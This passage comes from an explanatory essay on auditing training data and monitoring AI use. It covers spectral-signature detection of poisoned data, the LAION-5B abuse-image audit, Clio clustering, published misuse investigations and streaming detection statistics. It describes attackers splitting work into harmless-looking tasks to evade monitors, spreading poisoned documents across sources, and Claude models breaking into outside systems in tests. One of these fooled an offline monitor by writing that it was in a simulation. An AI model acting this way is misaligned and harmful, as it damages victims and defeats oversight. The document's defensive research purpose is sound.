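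The method also discards a lot of clean data. When it allows for 250 poisoned images per class, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so its precision is below 7%. The other 3,500 or more are clean, and make up about 7% of the clean set. Losing this much clean data is usually acceptable for a training set, as it was with the low threshold in *Deep Ignorance*.

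### Why one reading is not enough

A single-pass check can find the direction of greatest variance without storing the records. It needs the number of records *n*, a running sum of the representations *x*, and a running sum of the products *xxᵀ*, a *d*-by-*d* table that multiplies every number in the list by every other. If *m* is the mean, the table of variances and covariances is

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ*xxᵀ* − *mmᵀ*,

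and the direction is the top eigenvector of *C*. In the example, the sum of the records is (5, 5), and the sum of the products has 27 in both diagonal places and 25 in the other two. Dividing by five and subtracting *mmᵀ* leaves 4.4 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, whose top eigenvector is the diagonal direction. With 4,096 numbers per record, the table has about 17 million entries, whether the set contains a thousand records or a billion.

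But the program can't score the records reliably during the first pass, because it doesn't yet know the direction. If the poisoned record comes last, for example, the first four records vary equally in all directions, so the program has no direction to score them against. It therefore needs a second pass, for which it could reread the documents or use representations stored during the first pass. Storing representations of 500 million documents would take about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number. Somebody also has to train a model on the same data before the first pass.

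### One poisoned record in a million

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the records. Suppose that the variance within the clean group and within the poisoned group is at most σ² in every direction, and that the means of the two groups are a distance Δ apart. If

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off separates the groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side. The paper gives this for any ε below one half, but the inequalities in its proof support the constant 6 only up to about 5%. When ε is close to one half the statement can fail, because the overall mean then lies midway between the groups and both get similar scores. For rare poison the condition holds.

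At ε = 5%, the means must be √120, or about 11, standard deviations apart. At one poisoned record in a million, they must be √6,000,000, or about 2,450, apart. The required distance grows because the poisoned records add only about εΔ² to the variance along the line between the two means. With one poisoned record in a million and means 11 standard deviations apart, they add 0.012% of σ². Almost any ordinary difference among documents, such as language or topic, would produce more variance than that, so the method would score the records along the wrong direction.

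The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst possible distribution of the data, so in practice the method may find poison that is closer or rarer. A version of the proof for finite datasets raises the constant to 10 and requires on the order of *d* log *n*/ε records. With 4,096 numbers per record and ε at one in a million, that is roughly 100 billion records, ignoring a constant the proof doesn't specify. Shares this small are realistic, since researchers have planted a behaviour in language models with about 250 documents, which is one in two million in a set of 500 million.

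An auditor can improve the odds of finding poisoned data by dividing the training set. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, examining each class separately raised the poisoned share from about 0.5% to about 5%. Text for a language model has no such classes, but an auditor can divide it by source. If 500 poisoned documents in a set of 500 million all came from a website with 10,000 pages, they would be one in a million of the whole set but 5% of the site. Dividing by source works only if the attacker has not spread the poisoned documents over many sites.

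*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that read program code. Every attack in the study succeeded fully, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. Activation clustering, a rival method also from 2018, splits each class's representations into two groups and treats an unusually small or distinct group as suspect. It too needs a trained model, and its standard grouping algorithm goes through the stored representations several times.

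Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, start from the fact that poisoning must change the data enough to change the model. They prove that a statistical test can then detect the attack more often than guessing would, however much computing power the attacker has. In their experiments on images, the error rates were within about a percentage point of those of the best existing methods. However, their guarantee covers a source that was clean at some earlier time, which is hard to establish for a web crawl. Some planted data also gets past whole-set defences.

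### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known audit of a released training set looked for a harm that is visible in a single record. LAION-5B, published by the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material.

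Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the work to Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The work began after an outsider raised concerns, and the first sample produced no matches. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with perceptual hashes of known abuse images. It accepted five queries a second by default, so checking 5.8 billion images would have taken about 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be sexually explicit. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such images, checked the matches.

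Thiel then used confirmed matches to find others. LAION-5B came with a numerical representation of each image's content, which let Thiel search for the images most similar to a confirmed match. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the data, 27 matches led to 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised another 88 among those still online. The 88 included 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. Thiel also ran a classifier from Thorn to find images that were not yet on any list, and compared exact hashes in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

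The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Confirmed links made up about one in 5.8 million. About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so nobody could examine their images, though models trained earlier may have learned from them.

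LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that the organisation had computed exact hashes of all the images in early 2023, to stop anyone from swapping the picture behind a link. It compared these with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. Because the hashes already existed, LAION could check the images without opening any links, including images that had since disappeared from the web.

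LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes estimates of many thousands. It is an upper bound for listed images that people could still reach, since many of the links are probably dead. It doesn't limit the number of abuse images in the original dataset, because exact hashes miss resized copies and the lists contain only reported images. Thiel's own guess was two to five times what the audit had found.

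Publishing the correction was also difficult, since a list of the deleted links would have served as a directory of illegal images. LAION avoided this by removing about 65 million links that had high scores for explicit content and suspicious keywords. Anyone with an old copy can delete every link missing from the new version without learning which few led to illegal images.

The audit only partly supports the case for whole-set access. Hash matching checks each item separately, and Thiel points out that LAION could have removed all known abuse images while it was collecting the data. The neighbour search did need the whole set, and the final clean-up was possible because LAION had kept hashes that it computed for a different purpose.

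### Searching a training set like a library

An auditor can search an indexed training set for a particular phrase without rereading all of it. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such an index with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the order is "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog", "the dog", which puts both occurrences of "the" next to each other. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for each in a text of a trillion tokens.

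The index takes seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues built it for a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. It counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that compresses the text and the index together to 44% of the size of the original text. Its searches take longer, from under half a second for a short phrase to 25 seconds for a passage of 1,000 characters in the largest dataset.

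Anyone can use these indexes over the internet. By July 2025 the infini-gram service had answered over 700 million queries, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025). Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists an index of 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. An outsider can count how often a suspected trigger phrase occurs and read the documents that contain it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer and finds training text that matches it word for word.

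Xu and colleagues used their index to check whether test questions had leaked into web data. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the data. Of 24 well-known tests, 12 had a notable share of leaked questions, and in one the share reached 40%. These leaks can't be detected from a single web page alone, because a quiz question on a page is harmless unless the same question is in the test.

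These searches find only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. In passages longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match, and the true source no longer came first in the results. An auditor must also know what to search for, and an attacker will keep the trigger secret.

### Cost, access and timing

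The computing resources needed for a full-dataset audit depend heavily on the method. Indexing about 6 trillion tokens of training data for OLMo 3 took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and 52 terabytes of storage, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). That would take about three weeks on a single machine with 128 processors. Xu and colleagues estimate that 1,500 such machines could index all of Common Crawl in 19 hours. For comparison, Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 hours on H100 chips just to train test models for FineWeb. The resources required are therefore a weak objection to indexes and near-duplicate searches for a company that trains large models.

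The amount of compute required is a strong objection to methods that train many models. Lin and colleagues estimate each record's effect by training models on random subsets of the data and fitting a regression. The number of models grows with *k* log *N*, where *k* is the number of influential records and *N* is the size of the training set. This is a large improvement on earlier methods, but finding 250 poisoned documents among 500 million would still take about 5,000 training runs, ignoring constants. Spectral signatures require two runs, one before cleaning the data and one after, which is still a lot of compute for a large language model.

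Access is a harder problem than cost for outside auditors. Thiel noted that the audit of LAION-5B was possible only because the dataset was open. An outsider without the data can still test whether a model was trained on a given text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines several such tests, which use the probabilities a model gives to each token of a document. The combined test can help an author who suspects that a company trained on a particular book, but it can't show an auditor what else is in the training set. A developer that wants to keep its data secret could let auditors submit queries to a private index, or accept lists of hashes from them, as LAION did.

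The objection about timing applies mainly to audits that start late. A developer can search for duplicates and known images before training and run spectral signatures on the trained model before release.

LAION-5B was audited after developers had already trained models on it, and cleaning the dataset did not change those models. Thiel thought that most of the harm was in them. The report advised platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel estimated that users had by then built thousands of other models from it.

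## The view that the full history of use must be kept and searched

Investigators of AI misuse often start with a clue from outside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a user who produced daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of it looked like an ordinary local journalist's work. After a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic conducted its own review and linked the user to a Russian state influence operation.

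The argument for keeping usage records is that such a tip is much less useful without them. In the invented log, nothing in request 1 (for a list of machines on the Dunmore network) or request 7 (for a check of Dunmore passwords) would cause an item filter to flag it. Suppose Dunmore discovers the break-in a week later and calls the provider. An investigator with the log can search for "Dunmore", find both requests, and then read everything else that accounts A and B sent, which may reveal other victims. Without the log, the investigator can only wait for the attacker's next request.

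A monitor that recorded every company name would have worked just as well in this case. But the useful clue might have been a network address, an odd file name or a sentence repeated in the attacker's instructions. A designer who tried to record everything that might matter later would store most of the log.

Some harms also depend on who is asking. Anthropic describes two researchers who used its model Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to new medicines or weapons. The company's biology classifier let most of it through, as intended, because it is built to keep novices away from known weapons and can't reliably infer a specialist's purpose from technical text. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harmful use.

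### How Clio groups conversations

Without a tip, an investigator needs a way to notice patterns that nobody has thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works on a stored collection of conversations, in five steps:

1. A language model writes down a few attributes of each conversation, called facets, such as the task the user wanted done. It leaves out private details. Ordinary software adds simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
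2. Another model converts one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Privacy thresholds remove any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model deletes any summary that still contains private information.

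Clio then arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, under a few dozen broad headings that staff can browse.

The third step needs stored data because k-means goes through the embeddings repeatedly. Suppose each embedding is a single number, five conversations have the values 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, and the program has to form two clusters. It might start with centres at 1 and 2. Each conversation joins the nearest centre, which leaves the first conversation alone and puts the other four together. The program then moves each centre to the average of its cluster, which gives 1 and 6, and assigns the conversations again. Now 2 and 3 join the first cluster, the centres move to 2 and 9.5, and further passes change nothing. A program that assigned each conversation permanently on arrival would have left 2 and 3 in the wrong cluster.

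Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing.

However, the privacy thresholds can hide small cases of misuse from an investigator. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. That minimum would hide the Dunmore break-in, which involved two requests from two accounts. Anthropic therefore drops the thresholds and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to look for misuse, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

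### What Clio found and what it misses

In one search, Clio grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so even a perfect classifier that read one conversation at a time would have passed them all. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

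In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play. A classifier could have flagged each of these conversations, but Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

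Tamkin and colleagues also found mistakes by the classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A better item filter could correct these errors, but Anthropic needed stored conversations to find them.

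Clio works best when a harm produces many similar conversations, and it doesn't need all of them. A 1% sample of 10,000 nearly identical requests still contains about 100, which is enough to form a cluster. Clio's developers say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harm is absent. Clio is therefore a reason to keep a good sample, but an investigator following up a tip may need one particular conversation that the sample left out.

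Newer systems go further in different ways. Sumers, who also worked on Clio, helped develop hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This method can expose a click farm. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups transcripts as they arrive. For its largest search of 2026, Anthropic had Claude read millions of suspicious transcripts directly.

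### Three operations spread over many sessions

Clio's published successes mostly concern spam and broken terms of service. Anthropic's later investigations deal with more serious harm, but the company chose which cases to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how often such investigations fail.

The best-known case is the 2025 espionage campaign that Brown and colleagues recount. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins among roughly 30 targets. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and claimed to work for security companies testing defences. Their software kept track of the whole campaign across sessions, but a stateless monitor could have checked only the current session.

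Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, far more than human operators could have managed. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. The company has not said when the campaign began, so we don't know how long it went undetected, but the attackers stole data before Anthropic stopped them. A simple count of requests per account might have raised the first alarm, but investigators needed the content of the sessions to identify the victims and the other accounts.

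The second operation targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It ran several activities in parallel, including break-ins, surveys of foreign government networks, a search for flaws in security products, and the collection of public military documents. A session that downloads public documents looks like research, and one that tests a security product in a laboratory looks like normal work for a security company. The break-ins would have been easier to notice.

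These lines of work shared tools and infrastructure, and the group's agents carried target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next. Such traces can link sessions that have little else in common, though Anthropic does not explain exactly how its investigators used them. It also does not say how long it took to detect the group. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month, so the group was probably active for at least a month before Anthropic banned it.

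The third case is illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. An automated coding tool can easily send that many, and much of the campaign consisted of software engineering tasks.

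Here the individual requests did contain a clue, a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. A single user might have an innocent reason for such an instruction, but it is harder to explain why thousands of accounts would use the same one. Anthropic says it also looks for irregular activity in account metadata and tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one by one.

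Even at the peak rate, 151 million exchanges would take about 50 days. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts during the campaign, but the traffic moved to a second pool, and Alibaba collected enough material to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

### Incidents that only a later search found

Stored records can also reveal harm that a developer's own models have done. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. No live alert had caught them, and Anthropic found all four by searching transcripts afterwards.

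The July review of about 141,000 runs had found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

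This is strong evidence for keeping records. The four incidents took place in seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. By the time Anthropic started looking, the January run was six months old. The wide search found all the known incidents again, which suggests that it worked, but Anthropic had designed it with those incidents in mind, so it might do less well on kinds of harm nobody has discovered yet.

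The same incidents also provide evidence for live checks. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its public products, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic tried its monitors on the old transcripts and found that the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three incidents found in July.

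A new offline monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, did worse. It would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The monitor had access to the complete record, but it wrongly concluded that no real harm was taking place because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

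### When the search comes too late

A later search often finds harm that has already happened. The malicious package was online for only about an hour, according to Anthropic, but 15 real systems ran it in that time. In one of the thefts in the September 2026 threat report, the attackers went from first access to copying data in bulk within hours. In another, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A nightly search would probably have come too late for both victims.

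A search after the first attacks could still have helped later targets. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one method that had worked. If a search had identified the attacker after the first day, Anthropic could have cut off access and warned many of the remaining targets. An activist who broke into the systems of European political organisations ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys. A one-day delay matters much less for operations that last weeks than for a single break-in.

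Later searches can also improve live checks. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing earlier detection of attacks by autonomous agents. Later searches can also help victims, since one that hasn't noticed a break-in may not know to change its passwords until somebody tells it.

This reply fails for some harms. Nobody can take back instructions for a weapon or answers that a competitor has already used in training. Banning accounts also achieves less when the attacker has thousands more ready, as Alibaba did.

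### When nobody reads the log properly

Stored logs protect people only if someone reviews them competently. Anthropic had the January transcript for seven months before anyone recognised what had happened. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well a company examines its own logs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. Part of the argument concerns how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models, and it treats monitoring after an action separately from measures that block one.

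Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in the company's argument, but it can't establish whether the monitors work or whether anyone follows up on their alerts.

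Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues took on the work before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews.

Thorough review also takes people's time. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of the wide search, staff would have had to read 920 false alarms to find seven harmful runs. A company that searches its records every day would have to keep paying for this work, and tired reviewers may start to dismiss real cases.

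The best reply is that a provider can correct a poor review as long as the records still exist. Anthropic's August search corrected a July omission using a transcript far older than the 30 days for which OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs by default. Other people can search the records too. Under a separate agreement from the one for the risk report, Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts to investigate the four incidents, including transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

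## The view that a bounded memory is enough: summaries, running tests and sliding windows

In the invented log, a fingerprint of each request was enough to catch the repeated café reviews, and a running list of company names would have been enough to catch the break-in. Neither method needs the text of old requests. Defenders of bounded memory think this is typical, because most questions worth asking about past traffic have short answers, such as a count, a rate or a list of the most common prompts, and a program can keep those answers up to date while it discards the text.

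A half-megabyte summary can cover a stream of any length, and a running test can raise an alarm during an attack instead of after a nightly search. These tools also have proven limits on their errors, which no one can offer for a language model that reads logs.

### Finding the commonest items

Suppose a provider wants to know which instructions make up an unusually large share of its traffic. An exact answer requires a counter for each different instruction. The Misra-Gries method, from 1982, uses only *k* − 1 counters and always keeps every item that makes up more than 1/*k* of the stream. With *k* = 2, it is the majority method from the invented log, with one stored name and one counter.

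If a new item already has a counter, the program adds one to it. If it has none and a counter is free, the item gets that counter, set to one. Otherwise the program subtracts one from every counter, frees those that reach zero, and does not store the new item. Here is the method with *k* = 3, and so two counters, on ten prompts:

| No. | Prompt | Counters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A: 1 |
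| 2 | B | A: 1, B: 1 |
| 3 | A | A: 2, B: 1 |
| 4 | C | A: 1 |
| 5 | A | A: 2 |
| 6 | B | A: 2, B: 1 |
| 7 | D | A: 1 |
| 8 | A | A: 2 |
| 9 | B | A: 2, B: 1 |
| 10 | E | A: 1 |

Prompt A made up four of the ten prompts, more than a third, and it still has a counter at the end. The method cannot lose it, because each subtraction cancels three prompts (the new one and one from each counter), and ten prompts allow at most three subtractions. For the same reason, A's final count is at most three too low. A prompt can also have a counter without making up more than a third of the stream, as B did after the ninth prompt, when it made up exactly a third.

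With 999 counters, the method keeps every item that makes up more than 0.1% of the traffic. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day. If a provider handled a billion requests a day (an invented figure) and the whole campaign used the same instruction, that instruction would make up about 0.3% of the traffic and be sure to keep a counter. The method would drop the two Dunmore requests almost at once.

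### Counting any item, and keeping a fair sample

Misra-Gries gives little information about items that are not on its final list. The Count-Min sketch can estimate the count of any item, but someone must specify which item to look up. The sketch is a table of counters in which each row has its own hash function. When a prompt arrives, each function picks one cell in its row, and the program adds one to that cell. To estimate a prompt's count, the program finds the prompt's cell in every row and takes the smallest number. Different prompts sometimes share a cell, which can make an estimate too high but never too low.

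A table with *e*/ε columns (where *e* is about 2.718) and ln(1/δ) rows gives an estimate that is too high by at most ε times the length of the stream, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of one in 10,000 and a certainty of 99%, the table needs 27,183 columns and 5 rows, which is about 136,000 counters, or half a megabyte. After a million requests, an estimate will rarely be more than 100 too high. This is accurate enough to confirm that a prompt has arrived 5,000 times, but not to tell whether it has arrived twice or never. Data centres that use the same hash functions can each keep a table and add the tables together, cell by cell.

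Neither tool keeps readable conversations, so neither helps with a question that nobody thought of in advance. Reservoir sampling keeps a few conversations. The program stores the first *k* records. When a later record, number *n*, arrives, the program stores it with probability *k*/*n* and, if it does, deletes one of the older stored records at random. Every record so far then has the same chance, *k*/*n*, of being in the sample, even if the length of the stream is unknown. This works because a record already in the sample stays there after the next arrival with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which changes each earlier record's overall chance from *k*/*n* to *k*/(*n* + 1), the same as the new record's.

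A reservoir of 10,000 conversations can measure a 1% share to within about 0.2 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whether the stream contains a million conversations or a billion. An auditor can also read the conversations and think of new things to look for. But if the stream contains 100 million requests, the chance that the reservoir holds both Dunmore requests is about one in 100 million.

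### Counting over a sliding window

These summaries cover the whole stream, but a monitor often needs only the recent past, such as the number of flagged requests among the last million. To keep an exact count, the program must remember where each of those flags occurred, because it has to drop each one once a million newer requests have arrived. The exponential histogram, from 2002, saves memory by grouping flags, with small groups for recent flags and large ones for older flags.

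Each new flag starts as a group of one. A very small version allows at most two groups of each size, so when a third appears, the program merges the two oldest of that size into a group twice as large. After ten flags, the groups contain 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 flags, from oldest to newest. For each group, the program stores only the size and the position of its newest flag, and it deletes the group when that position leaves the window. Only the oldest group can therefore lie partly outside the window. In this example, the true count is between 7 and 10, and the program reports 8.5.

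Allowing up to 11 groups of each size keeps the error below 5%. A window containing a million flags then needs fewer than 200 groups.

### Detecting a change in a rate

A provider also needs a rule for deciding when a count has become alarming. The Shewhart chart, which factories have long used for quality control, judges each new observation alone and so wastes the evidence from many slightly unusual ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, explains how the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method adds up this evidence while storing a single number:

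*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log(*p*₁(*x*ₜ)/*p*₀(*x*ₜ)))

Here *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of observation *x* in normal times, and *p*₁(*x*) is its probability after the change. The log-likelihood ratio, log(*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)), is positive when *x* is more probable after the change than in normal times. The program raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose a classifier normally flags 1% of requests and the provider wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. A flagged request adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, to the sum. An unflagged one adds ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.0102, so about 68 unflagged requests cancel one flag. At the normal rate, the sum tends to fall, and the limit at zero stops it from becoming so negative that a later alarm would be delayed. After the change, the sum rises by an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039, per request.

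This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

*D*(*p*₁‖*p*₀) = Σ *p*₁(*x*) log(*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

Once the change has happened, each request adds an average of 0.0039 to the running sum of evidence for it. This average is zero only if nothing has changed. If the provider accepts one false alarm per million requests, it can set the threshold at ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. The sum then reaches the threshold after about 13.8/0.0039, or 3,500, requests. The classifier flags about 70 of those requests, when 35 would be normal.

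In general, the delay is about the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms, divided by the KL divergence. According to the survey, Lorden showed in 1971 that no method can do much better in the worst case when false alarms are rare. The delay depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Flag rate after the change (1% before) | KL divergence | Approximate delay, in requests |
|---|---|---|
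| 1.1% | 0.000049 | 280,000 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 12,600 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 330 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 96 |

Halving the size of a small change roughly quadruples the detection delay. Making false alarms rarer lengthens the delay much less. Reducing them from one per million requests to one per billion increases the delay for a rise to 2% only from 3,500 requests to 5,300.

Each row of the table assumes that the designer guessed the new rate correctly. If a CUSUM is designed to detect a rate of 2%, its statistic rises on average only when the true rate is above 1.44%, so it could run for a very long time at 1.3% without an alarm. Other versions estimate the new rate from the data, but most of them need to store more than one number. The usual compromise is to apply them to a window of recent observations.

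### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary significance test has a known false alarm rate only if a team decides in advance when to look at the data. A team that runs a 5% test on fresh data every day has a better than even chance of a false alarm within two weeks. Dividing the 5% among all future tests solves this problem but makes each test weaker.

E-processes allow constant checking. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines an e-process as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value, if the hypothesis under test is true, is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. If the hypothesis is that the flag rate is at most 1%, the gambler can start with $1, which doubles with every flagged request and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 with every unflagged one. At a rate of exactly 1%, the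 expected factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the game is fair. At lower rates, the gambler loses money on average.

A player in such a game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. A monitor that alerts at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every request for years. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to evaluate language models.

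The gambler's factors are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds up, but the gambler has no protection at zero. After 100,000 normal requests, the money has typically shrunk so much that it would take about 80,000 requests at the 2% rate to get back to $1. E-detectors avoid this by starting a new game with every request. One version adds up the money in all the games, and it too needs only one stored number:

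*T*ₜ = (1 + *T*ₜ₋₁) × *p*₁(*x*ₜ)/*p*₀(*x*ₜ)

While nothing has changed, the expected total is at most the amount staked, $1 per request. A monitor that raises an alarm when the total reaches $1 million therefore runs for at least a million requests, on average, before a false alarm.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses tests that stay valid at all times to monitor a deployed model's error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore changes in the data that don't make the model worse. Before deployment, their method calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate from a labelled test set. After deployment, it updates a lower bound on the live error rate with each new labelled case, and this bound has only a small chance of ever being too high. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound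 exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a model got 10% of 1,000 test cases wrong. In one simulation, a test set of this size added about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor would raise an alarm when the lower bound passed 17.5%. In an experiment with distorted images of handwritten digits, only moving the digits consistently harmed the model, although people would probably find this distortion the least confusing. A test for any change in the data could also have raised alarms about the harmless distortions.

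The method needs true labels, though they may arrive late. For a safety classifier, somebody must establish which requests were really harmful. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this work by letting another model label most cases and using a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. They tested the method on a language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or about step 450 when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. With only the true labels, it came at step 530. These delays are long given that the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

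Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment, because a long good record hides a recent decline. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that one can start a separate test at every step, as an e-detector does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another change-detection method, whose expected delay is shorter when the increase in error is larger.

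### Results on language models

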